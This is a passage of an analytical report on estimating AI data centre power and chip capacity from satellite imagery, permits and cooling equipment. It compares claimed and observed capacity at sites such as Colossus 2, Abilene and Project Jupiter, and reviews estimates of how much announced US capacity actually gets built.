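The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the caption appears to give the wrong number of towers. According to NDEE, 144,480 gallons a minute is the flow through 14 towers in two buildings, with 28 fan cells handling 5,160 gallons a minute each. Seven towers would account for only 106 MW, so the figures match only if the model's 210.5 MW also covers both buildings. That is very likely, because Epoch AI lists 79 MW of IT power per building, and a building that size would not need 210 MW of cooling.

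The 105 MW of cooling capacity is 1.33 times the 79 MW of IT power. That ratio is higher than it should be, because cooling capacity should fall between IT power and facility power, and Epoch AI's default for Google puts facility power at 1.2 times IT power. This may be because Google keeps one of the seven towers in reserve. With six running, the ratio would be 1.14. The permit therefore supports the model's estimate of cooling capacity, but not an analyst's judgement of how much of that capacity the computers need.

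### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI trusts a power figure calculated from a known number of chips more than one from cooling equipment. Usually the researchers don't know the number, and run the chip formula in reverse:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead allows for everything in a server besides the AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, lists Anthropic's Lake Mariner site with 210 MW and 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips. With the combined overhead of 1.74, those numbers imply about 960 watts per chip:

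210 MW ÷ (960 W × 1.74) ≈ 126,000 chips

Satellites cannot see which type of chip a data centre contains, so analysts have to assume it. Epoch AI gives each of the five existing and planned buildings at Google's Omaha campus the same 79 MW, but it estimates the computing capacity of the first at 40,000 H100e, the third at 111,000 and the fifth, which it expects in 2028, at about 400,000. The tenfold difference comes entirely from assumptions about which chips Google will have available when each building opens.

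On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Wuhu by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents. It had assumed that the site held only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but now thinks the site has a mixture that includes older Ascend chips and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips rose by about 70%, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

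Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. FAS considers this too pessimistic. The Wuhu and Omaha figures suggest that Heim and Pilz were right about chips, but images now give a usable estimate of how much power a site could draw.

### The size of the errors

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is roughly 71 to 140 MW. The method can therefore expose a claim that is wrong by a factor of two to four, but it can't show whether a site has 100 MW or 120 MW.

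Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity could be twice or half the figure from Epoch AI's cooling model, depending on how the operator runs the unit. The model was more accurate than this at the sites where Epoch AI could compare it with another source. It was almost exactly right in the two cases where the cooling capacity was known. Compared with other references, such as estimates from the number of chips, it gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data, which reduced the largest error.

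Estimates are less uncertain when a site offers several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI has six sources for the facility power of an Abilene building, including company reports, the cooling units and the number of chips. The resulting estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For Colossus, the estimates that FAS cites range from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The substations there allowed a better estimate. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, and a newer one looked about the same size in the images, so the FAS analyst inferred that it also supplied 150 MW. The utility's announcement gave the same figure for the newer one.

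The worst error that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Its first estimate for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which evaporate water. A fan on a cooling tower removes much more heat than one that only blows air over a coil. At Omaha, for example, each tower fan accounts for about 7.5 MW. The size of the Fairwater estimate made the mistake obvious, but a similar mistake at a smaller site might produce a believable number and go unnoticed.

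Independent errors at individual sites partly cancel when analysts add the sites into a total for a company or a country. But a wrong default assumption, such as a cooling overhead set too low for every site of a certain design, would bias the total in one direction.

### What the database misses

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It compared the capacity at the sites it tracks with a worldwide total based on its estimates of chip sales. The interval is wide because both numbers are uncertain. Coverage grew from about 15%, with 13 American sites, in November 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) to 44%, with 86 sites, in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The database now has 96 sites.

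Probably more than half of the world's AI chips are at sites that Epoch AI has not yet examined. Some are in older buildings, since its database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Many more may be in sites below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage. These are also harder to recognise because they can occupy existing offices or industrial buildings, without the rows of cooling units that make a large campus easy to identify.

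Smaller data centres could be confused with more buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity use doesn't help identify small sites either, because large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw power around the clock. A country that wanted to hide computing capacity could spread it over many small sites, with some loss of efficiency.

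The cooling model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres, because they have no obvious outside fans to count from above. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, but analysts must estimate its capacity from other evidence, such as generators, permits or the company's own statements. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power. Until then, estimates will tend to be less precise for Amazon than for its competitors.

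Analysts also depend on local rules for publishing permits. Some American counties publish detailed permits and others publish none, and the differences between countries are even greater. Without permits, analysts know little about buildings that a company has planned but not started.

### How other trackers work

Epoch AI is a non-profit that publishes its data and formulas. FAS is also a non-profit, but its work consists of a guide and two case studies, and its analyst had helped to build Epoch AI's database. Most other trackers sell their estimates to investors, utilities and technology companies, and outsiders can't check them as easily.

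SynMax, a commercial firm in Houston, focuses on construction timing. It collects weekly satellite images of each campus and records when builders clear the land, put up the first structures and finish construction. It then predicts an earliest, a median and a latest completion date from the time earlier projects took between these milestones. Weekly images reveal a stalled project much sooner than occasional ones would, but they don't show how many chips a building can hold.

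SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* tests the company's September 2025 predictions on 168 projects that were due to start by the end of June 2026. Twelve had a reported start date earlier than SynMax thought physically possible, and 11 of those missed it. The exception was a 30 MW site. About half the capacity on the whole list was late, so 11 out of 12 is much better than a guess. SynMax also counts 31 of 39 predictions as correct for projects whose reported date fell between its earliest and median estimates. The test covers one set of forecasts, and SynMax, which sells them, chose it.

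Cleanview relies more on documents. Its staff read hundreds of state environmental permits, then searched developers' websites, investor presentations and local news for other projects by the same companies or in the same counties. Three people spent most of a summer on the first list. This method finds projects before anyone has cleared the land, including many that may never be built. Cleanview lists the first Omaha building at 87 MW but doesn't state whether that is IT or facility power. Epoch AI's figure is 79 MW of IT power.

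SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* has much wider coverage, with figures for more than 6,000 facilities drawn from property records, permits, satellite images and requests under freedom-of-information laws. The firm says it reviews every site dozens of times a year. Its customers include cloud companies, chip makers and investors. The model's estimates may well be better than the free ones for small sites, but the public cannot measure the model's error rate.

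Researchers at Industrial Info Resources, another commercial firm, confirm details with plant managers, engineers and contractors, who know things that images can't show but may have reasons to slant their answers. In June 2026 the firm began combining its records with SynMax's weekly images, so customers can compare what project staff reported with the construction visible in the images.

### Telling a finished building from a working one

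A building can look complete for months before its computers run. Workers still have to install and connect racks, test the cooling and bring in power, and little of this is visible from above. FAS points out that a working data centre changes very little in satellite images. Cars in the car park show only that staff are there.

Epoch AI often infers a data centre's opening date from the state of its construction. Its record for Omaha marks the first building as operational in April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment for five. It dates the second building's opening to November 2024, eight months after the roof was finished, when the cooling towers looked nearly finished, but the researchers were not confident until April 2025. The third building's date, 30 June 2026, is an estimate based on how little work remained in mid-May.

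This kind of inference misled Epoch AI at Abilene, where sources disagree even about when the first two buildings started operating. Industrial Info Resources put the start of both at 31 July 2025, while Crusoe announced 30 September. In November 2025, Epoch AI described both as "likely fully operational" in an image from 26 September, but its later timeline has only one building operating in September. SynMax argues that data centres start operating soon after they are completed, which may be true of ordinary ones. At Abilene, where a building needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, the gap was long enough that Epoch AI's November estimate had twice as many buildings operating as its later one.

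Heat is a more direct sign. An infrared camera can show whether the cooling equipment is warm, which happens only if something inside is using power. Drone images in SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* showed raised temperatures at all the heat exchangers for Abilene's first two buildings, while workers were still installing those for the third and fourth. Epoch AI also uses drone images at some sites, including xAI's Colossus 2.

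SynMax's images of warm heat exchangers were good evidence that the buildings were drawing power. They couldn't show which chips produced the heat or what the chips were calculating, although SynMax called them definitive evidence that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were running AI work. Heat also doesn't prove that a building is in regular service. SynMax expected the first signs of heat from the next two buildings to be intermittent, as engineers tested the equipment.

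Thermal satellites could make such checks possible where nobody can fly a drone. The British company SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which active and dormant areas are easy to tell apart. It presented the image as showing activity in near real time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the image came from an earlier satellite whose camera had since failed. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026, and it entered commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Its pixels are 3.5 metres across, small enough to distinguish one building's cooling equipment from another's.

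Repeated thermal images would be more useful than a single one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for sites that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly, though a bitcoin mine might look the same. AI data centres use on average only 60% to 80% of the power they could draw, by Epoch AI's estimate, so an analyst who took a site's average heat as its maximum would understate its capacity by 20% to 40%.

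## Did individual sites reach the capacity claimed for them?

Analysts have tracked several large American sites long enough to compare the capacity claimed for them with what existed at the time of the claim and later. The later comparison also matters because a site far short of its claimed capacity in January may exceed it by June.

### Colossus 2

Musk's company xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, began clearing land for Colossus 2 in Memphis in February 2025. In mid-January 2026, Musk announced on X that the site was running, called it the first gigawatt training cluster and said it would grow to 1.5 GW by April. Some news outlets repeated this as fact. Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026) reported that the site was operating at 1 GW, more than San Francisco's peak electricity demand.

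On 19 January Epoch AI posted that Colossus 2 was running but lacked enough cooling, even in winter, for 550,000 Blackwell chips, the number behind Musk's claim of 1 GW. The site had about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), and Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW by May.

SpaceX later provided better evidence in its S-1, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. Misstatements in an S-1 can lead to lawsuits, so exaggerating there is riskier than on X. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 chips with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 chips with over 400 MW. Epoch AI matched these phases to satellite images from October 2025, April 2026 and June 2026. It takes "compute power" to mean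 the power of the chips and their servers, and adds 14% for other computing equipment. On that basis, it estimates total IT power at 239 MW from October, 490 MW in early April and 946 MW by mid-June.

In January the site had about 110,000 chips, a fifth of the 550,000. Including cooling and losses, it could draw roughly 335 MW, a third of a gigawatt.

How early Musk's claim was depends on whether he meant facility power or IT power. Facility power is the more generous measure. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4 between facility and IT power, Colossus 2 had about 690 MW of facility power on 6 April and 1,320 MW on 15 June, so it passed 1 GW three to five months after the announcement. Its IT power was still just short of 1 GW in June, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed 946 MW on 6 November. Epoch AI now lists 1,246 MW, which makes the claim about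 ten months early by IT power. On 25 September, eight months after the January post, Musk gave a chip count for Colossus 2 of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, exactly 550,000 in total, which Heffernan (2026) quotes in full in *SpaceX*.

The site also failed to reach the promised 1.5 GW by April. It had less than half of that early that month and probably didn't reach it until the autumn.

Colossus 2 wasn't the first site to reach 1 GW of facility power either, at least according to Epoch AI. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, passed that mark earlier, in March. New Carlisle was also the larger site in January, with 470,000 H100e against 278,000 at Colossus 2.

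The mid-2026 figure agrees well with other evidence. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted about 1,300 MW of generating capacity for Colossus 2 in images from May, enough to support about 930 MW of IT power at a ratio of 1.4 MW of generation per MW of IT power. SpaceX's quarterly report, which Heffernan also quotes, gives 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" for the whole company on 30 June. Subtracting the 340 MW that Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists for the older Memphis site leaves about 1,060 MW, 12% above Epoch AI's 946 MW for Colossus 2. SpaceX calculates its figure by multiplying the number of installed chips by the power they can draw, so it includes any chips that were installed but not yet running. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, and a customer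 paying that much would notice if most of the chips were missing.

Musk therefore claimed the capacity too early, but he was building it, and quickly. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (2025) reported that Solaris, xAI's turbine supplier, expected to have just over 1.1 GW running for xAI across both Memphis sites by the second quarter of 2027. By Cleanview's count, Colossus 2 alone had more than that a year before that date. The site took at most fifteen and a half months to go from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power, compared with about twenty-five months for New Carlisle.

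In early December 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 would roughly double its power within 30 days, from 1,246 MW to about 2.5 GW, according to the Russian-language report *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер станет в два раза мощнее* (2026). The same report gives his estimate that SpaceX adds about 0.5 GW of computing a month, equivalent to some 220,000 GB300 chips with their cooling and other equipment. At that rate, adding another 1.25 GW would take two and a half months. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, has confirmed that it connected the site to its grid, which Musk said would add almost a gigawatt. But Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, pointed out that it confirmed neither that figure nor how much power was available immediately. Skidmore expects two more buildings to bring the site to 1.7 GW. The 30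 days end in early January 2027, and if Musk's earlier claims are a guide, the site will reach 2.5 GW some months after that.

### Abilene

At Abilene, it was the outside estimate that was too high. Epoch AI had counted four buildings as working and halved its figure after Oracle's post of 22 April 2026.

The mistake was understandable, because the third and fourth buildings looked complete in an image from 24 March and a regulatory filing listed the fourth as due by then. The only visible hint that they weren't yet in full use was that their car parks held fewer cars than those beside the first two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that both buildings started operating on 23 May, but that date is also a guess, which assumes they started a month after Oracle's post. If it is right, Epoch AI was wrong about capacity by a factor of two and about timing by little more than a month.

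Abilene has since grown quickly. In late July the last four buildings had roofs, but workers were still fitting them out. On 10 September Oracle reported that 618 MW had been delivered, but it gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that those two began operating on 1 November, which would bring the site to its full 824 MW of IT power.

The last step deserves some caution. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 then needed seven months. A similar inference, from outward appearance and usual fit-out times, had been too early in April. Oracle has vouched for the 618 MW but not yet for the remaining 206 MW.

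Abilene also shows that a site can reach its planned size even when a larger plan fails. OpenAI had intended to expand there to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since joined Crusoe to develop the adjoining 900 MW. Epoch AI cited this in its April overview as an example of plans changing after construction has begun. Counting 2.1 GW at Abilene toward OpenAI's future capacity would have been wrong, though the town may still reach that total.

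### Delays that SemiAnalysis traced

Oracle and Musk have access to enormous amounts of money, but smaller developers don't. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., SemiAnalysis, 2026) compares what was promised with what resulted at several of the smaller developers' projects.

Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has a 300 MW campus in New Jersey. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025 DataOne set a schedule of 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year, which Nebius later repeated. DataOne planned to save time with precast concrete and parts made off site, and the shell went up very quickly. But suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the power and cooling systems took far longer than building the shell. In September an executive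 still described the first 50 MW as about to be delivered, while SemiAnalysis' images showed workers installing only enough rooftop chillers for 25 MW.

DataOne delivered the first 25 MW around October, three months late. On 15 December the second set of chillers was still being installed, so Nebius still had about 25 MW. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, which made the second 25 MW four or five months late. Knuhtsen and colleagues congratulate the builders on a pace that is still very fast for the industry, but a lender who had counted on the 100 MW promised for the end of the year would have found about a quarter of it.

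Core Scientific, which builds data centres for other companies, had a longer delay at Denton, Texas. Its customer there is CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips.

In late 2024, Core Scientific planned to start handing over space at Denton and other sites to CoreWeave by mid-2025. A quarter later, it reported permitting problems, which it said it had resolved, and a redesign to suit Nvidia's GB200 racks. It forecast 250 MW by the end of 2025. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, it blamed weather and construction for further delay. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer contributed.

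An image of Denton from 29 October 2025, two months before the deadline, showed several buildings without chillers. Chips can't run without cooling, so the image made clear that Core Scientific would miss the deadline, though not by how much. SemiAnalysis warned its clients before CoreWeave next reported its earnings.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, and one of the successes it claims in the same article is only an agreement between two forecasts. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that they had "successfully predicted" CoreWeave's 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, citing CoreWeave's guidance to investors, which gave exactly that figure.

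**Project Jupiter** is the hardest of these cases to judge because the deadline for its claimed capacity hasn't passed. STACK Infrastructure is building the Stargate site for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with a planned 1,750 MW of IT power. Operations were publicly scheduled to begin at the end of 2026. On 10 June 2026, Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects no power there until 2029.

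Project Jupiter was going to generate its own electricity in two gas-fired plants. Under US air-quality rules, a plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces a much stricter review, and the limits proposed for the two plants were 248.90 and 249.97 tons. New Mexico's environment department calculated in December 2025 that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and in March it postponed its decision and ordered a public hearing. In April Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons. Fuel cells are untested at this scale. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Project Jupiter will be 2,400 times larger than the Honda office park that Bloom features on its website.

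Fuel cells need gas too, and all of it was to come through one new pipeline, which the pipeline company had contracted to open on 15 August 2026. In March the state's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review and asked for routes that avoid that land. The company replied in sworn filings that no such route is workable. SemiAnalysis moved its date to 2029 for this reason. Oracle gave investors its 2027 date a few weeks after the federal review began.

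Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside its control excuse it from a contract. According to Brian Martucci of Utility Dive, quoted in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), the company wanted to protect itself financially in case the project was delayed or cancelled after state regulators blocked the pipeline. The notice is strong evidence that the pipeline problem is as serious as SemiAnalysis thought, since Oracle had an incentive to play it down. It doesn't establish the 2029 date, and in November Epoch AI still projected that the whole campus would be complete in 2028. Satellite images showed foundation work in the spring, but they are of limited help because the builders could finish all four buildings without having any way to power them.

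Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe announcements with much less substance. A company called Energy Abundance unveiled Data City, a 5 GW campus of which 300 MW was to start in 2026. SemiAnalysis has found no news of it since and no physical progress in satellite images. In a more typical case, Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW site in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025, before it had many of its approvals, with 50 MW to run by the third quarter of 2026. It has since broken ground and received county approval, but by June 2026 it hadn't started building the shell of the first phase. Some public estimates listed the full 1.2 GW for 2026, a date Cloudburst never gave for it.

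### Epoch AI's forecast for five sites

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power. The table checks those predictions against Epoch AI's current pages for the sites, converting IT power to facility power with a ratio of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for SpaceX and Oracle. For Microsoft and Meta it gives results with both ratios, because it isn't clear which of Epoch AI's two defaults applies to them.

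| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power on later estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 0.75 GW in December 2025, 1.09 GW in late March 2026 | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 0.69 GW in early April, 1.32 GW in mid-June | One to four months late |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | 0.76 to 0.89 GW since June | Not reached, no growth projected |
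| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.81 to 0.95 GW at the end of November | Not reached, projected for January to July 2027 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 0.87 GW in September, 1.15 GW in early November | About three months late |

None of the five sites reached its claimed capacity by the forecast date. Three reached it within about four months afterward and two still haven't, even though the forecast was made no more than nine months ahead.

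The reasons differ from site to site. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's February date matched xAI's own plan to finish in 12 months, but by January Epoch AI had moved the date to May. For Fayetteville, Georgia, both the size and the timing were wrong. In *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, Epoch AI now puts the four finished buildings at 636 MW of IT power and expects no more. Two more shells are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

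Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, which houses many of its chips in weatherproof tents, was short of electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 in which the roof vents of four tents glowed and those of two neighbouring tents did not. The power plant beside them was running at about 69% of its capacity, consistent with four of the six tents running. Further north, twelve more tents looked finished but were waiting for their power plants. An analyst with only daylight pictures could easily have counted all of these tents as operating.

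New Carlisle came closest to its claimed date, but its estimated timing is also among the least certain. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's buildings, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on roofs, generators and how long earlier buildings took.

Epoch AI checked its own forecast here, using the same methods that produced it. If New Carlisle's true capacity in December 2025 was 1.4 times the estimate, at the edge of Epoch AI's usual margin of error, the site already had slightly more than 1 GW and the forecast was correct. Epoch AI also warns that a site may already be well past 1 GW when a new image or permit first shows that it has reached that level. Such errors could account for one apparent miss, but they poorly explain five misses in the same direction unless the later estimates are all too low for some common reason. More likely, Epoch AI, like the builders,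 allowed too little time for power and fitting out.

Epoch AI's timing errors were about as long as Musk's, if he meant facility power. But Epoch AI wrote that the sites would "likely" pass 1 GW next year, while Musk wrote that his already had.

### Early claims and the stage they describe

Nearly all the speakers in these cases were describing real projects. Colossus 2 reached the gigawatt claimed for it, the buildings at Abilene came into use, and Nebius got its first 50 MW. Data City is the exception, though nobody has shown that its promoters were insincere.

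A few months' delay was enough to produce very large errors, because these sites grow quickly and in large steps. Colossus 2 roughly quadrupled its IT power between January and June, so Musk's figure was three times too high in January but roughly right by early summer. DataOne's delays of three to five months left Nebius with a quarter of the promised capacity. Such figures are often tolerably accurate as forecasts for later in the year, but they can be wrong by a factor of two to four as statements of current capacity. Project Jupiter is an exception, because a blocked pipeline can delay a site by years, while late chillers delay it by weeks.

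Most of these claims were much more accurate about a site's eventual size than about its stage, meaning whether a building was planned, finished, powered or running chips. Sometimes the error was a single word. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that New Carlisle "became fully operational in October 2025", but a few lines later reported that seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. Those seven had about 400 MW of IT power, and the article gives 2.2 GW for the finished campus. Amazon's cloud chief was more exact that month, saying that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits seven buildings.

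These cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Colossus 2 and Abilene are included because they are huge and people argued about them. SemiAnalysis picked its examples from delays it had spotted, for an article that advertises its data, so a site that opened quietly on schedule had little chance of being mentioned. Epoch AI's five sites are biased in the other direction, because all of them were well under construction when it made its forecast.

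## How much of the announced US capacity gets built?

The national completion rate depends on which list of projects is used as the denominator, and the lists differ greatly in size. In January 2026, Maguire's *Charting the data center development roadmap in key US states* put planned US capacity at just over 150 GW, using filings that Cleanview had collected. By June, Knuhtsen and colleagues put the large-load queues, in which developers wait for big new grid connections, at more than 1,000 GW. Cleanview (2026) found 58 GW under construction in November, which is 39% of the January total but under 6% of the queues.

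### The 12 GW due in 2026

The year's best-known claim about delays started with Sightline Climate, an energy and infrastructure research firm. In February, Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, thought that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might be late, since 26% of the capacity due in 2025 had slipped. The firm had listed 777 data centres above 50 MW, totalling 190 GW, that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of these, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no sign of progress, although such sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

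That estimate covered the whole world and was mostly about delays. In Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026), Wang said that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), a record of nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, and Wang expected 2026 to exceed it.

On 1 April, Bloomberg (2026) published Sightline's estimate that up to 12 GW of US capacity was due to open during the year and that a third of it, about 4 GW, was under construction. Later critics compared the 12 GW with 5 GW, which appears to be the world figure from February. Bloomberg also wrote that almost half of the US data centres planned for 2026 "are expected to be delayed or canceled", without naming a source for that claim. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed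 or canceled* (2026), stated this as fact, though the article described a projection. In late July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported the February figures as a recent outlook. By then Sightline had changed its name to Currence.

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues replied for SemiAnalysis that Sightline's list consists mainly of large, publicly announced projects, many of them from inexperienced developers and so especially likely to be delayed. In their own satellite data, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction at sites they were building for themselves.

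SemiAnalysis also argued that most of the capacity Sightline flagged never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. In June 2025, for example, APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. SemiAnalysis expects projects like that to open in 2028 or later. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the large cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for sites that specialist developers build and lease out.

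Another count supports the complaint that Sightline's list is incomplete. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of additions worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) put that year's additions in the United States alone at 8.5 GW. Part of the gap arises because Sightline leaves out smaller sites and anything announced before 2024.

Cleanview's record of construction starts shows a larger gap. Developers started building 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026, 8.4 GW in the third and 4.6 GW in October, a total of 24.7 GW. Cleanview had 58 GW under construction in November, so at least 33 GW was already under way when Bloomberg published. Sightline's figures for 2026 and 2027 total about 10 GW, including the 6.3 GW for 2027 quoted in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). Some of Cleanview's 33 GW won't open until 2028, and the two firms may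 define construction differently, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

The steadiness of SemiAnalysis' own forecast is weaker evidence, because a forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues also blamed the inflated lists on people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to compile press releases, but they didn't show that Sightline works this way.

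The two firms disagree less about 2026 than their headlines suggest. If Sightline's range holds for the United States, 6 to 8 GW of the 12 GW will open on time, and SemiAnalysis never expected most of the rest to open that year. APR Energy's broken promise is relevant to a lender judging whether developers keep their dates, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of how much computing power will exist in December, because there was never much reason to believe the promise.

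### Late or never built

Currence now makes a stronger claim than the one SemiAnalysis attacked. In *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, published in its newsletter CTVC, it estimates that roughly half of announced US capacity "will never get built". Most of the delay figures measure lateness instead, so they count a project that opens a month behind schedule as a failure even though it was built.

Goldman Sachs tracks data centre delays. Historically, about 72% of the data centres due within the next four quarters opened on time. The bank expects about 60% for the coming year and roughly 50% over the next two years, partly because projects further from their opening date have more time to go wrong. Similarly, about half the capacity due by June 2026 on SynMax's test list was late.

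The best historical evidence on abandonment comes from *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the Federal Reserve. It covers about 1,700 American data-centre projects recorded by Dodge Construction Network, whose data the Census Bureau also uses for its construction statistics. Developers abandoned 33% of the projects in planning, with the rate varying between about 20% and 45% from year to year. They abandoned few once construction had started. An earlier study found a planning-stage abandonment rate of 46% for commercial buildings in general.

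But those records contain very little of the AI boom. Brandsaas and colleagues treat a project as abandoned when it has spent at least 48 months in planning without starting, because about 95% of the projects that ever start do so within four years. A campus announced in 2024 can't count as abandoned until 2028, and they excluded recent plans that hadn't yet moved forward from the calculation. Projects have also grown, from an average planned value of about $114 million between 2019 and 2022 to almost $2 billion in 2025. Larger projects were no more likely to be abandoned in the past, but the 30% rate for those above $250 million comes from only 169 projects.

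Estimates for the current pipeline are much lower. *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (David Goldman, CNN, 2026) quotes Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a real estate professor at Columbia Business School, who expects developers to build 180 GW (32%) of the 565 GW now planned over the next decade and calls the rest "implausible". In October, *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a similar estimate without saying who made it. It may be an update of Van Nieuwerburgh's, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

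Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimate that 35% to 40% of announced capacity worldwide is at risk of delay or cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise*.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 32% and the 67% implied by the Fed economists' figures probably differ so much mainly because it is easier for a project to get onto one list than the other. A developer can announce a campus with a press release, while a project in Dodge's records has usually got somewhat further. Aurora Energy Research started with 780 GW of announced US capacity and kept projects that had control of a site, permits or an active request for a grid connection. Even these mild conditions left only 277 GW, or 36%, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem*. Newcomers accounted for 145 GW of this, and operators whose plans are at least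 ten times their present size accounted for another 51 GW. The remaining 81 GW is about a tenth of the announced total.

Counting projects instead of gigawatts also changes the answer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 53% of US projects had passed the permitting stage, but these accounted for only 32% of planned capacity, according to DCNN's *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (2026). Larger projects therefore tend to be less advanced. Brandsaas and colleagues simulated future investment and found that the total depended heavily on whether a handful of giant projects survived.

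| Estimate | Date | Projects counted | Test | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandsaas and colleagues | December 2025 | US plans recorded since 2003 | Not abandoned in planning | 67% |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | US capacity due within one year | Opens on time | About 60% |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | US capacity due within two years | Opens on time | About 50% |
| Wood Mackenzie | First quarter of 2026 | US projects, 331 GW in all | In active development | About 40% |
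| Currence | Mid-2026 | Announced US capacity | Ever built | About 50% |
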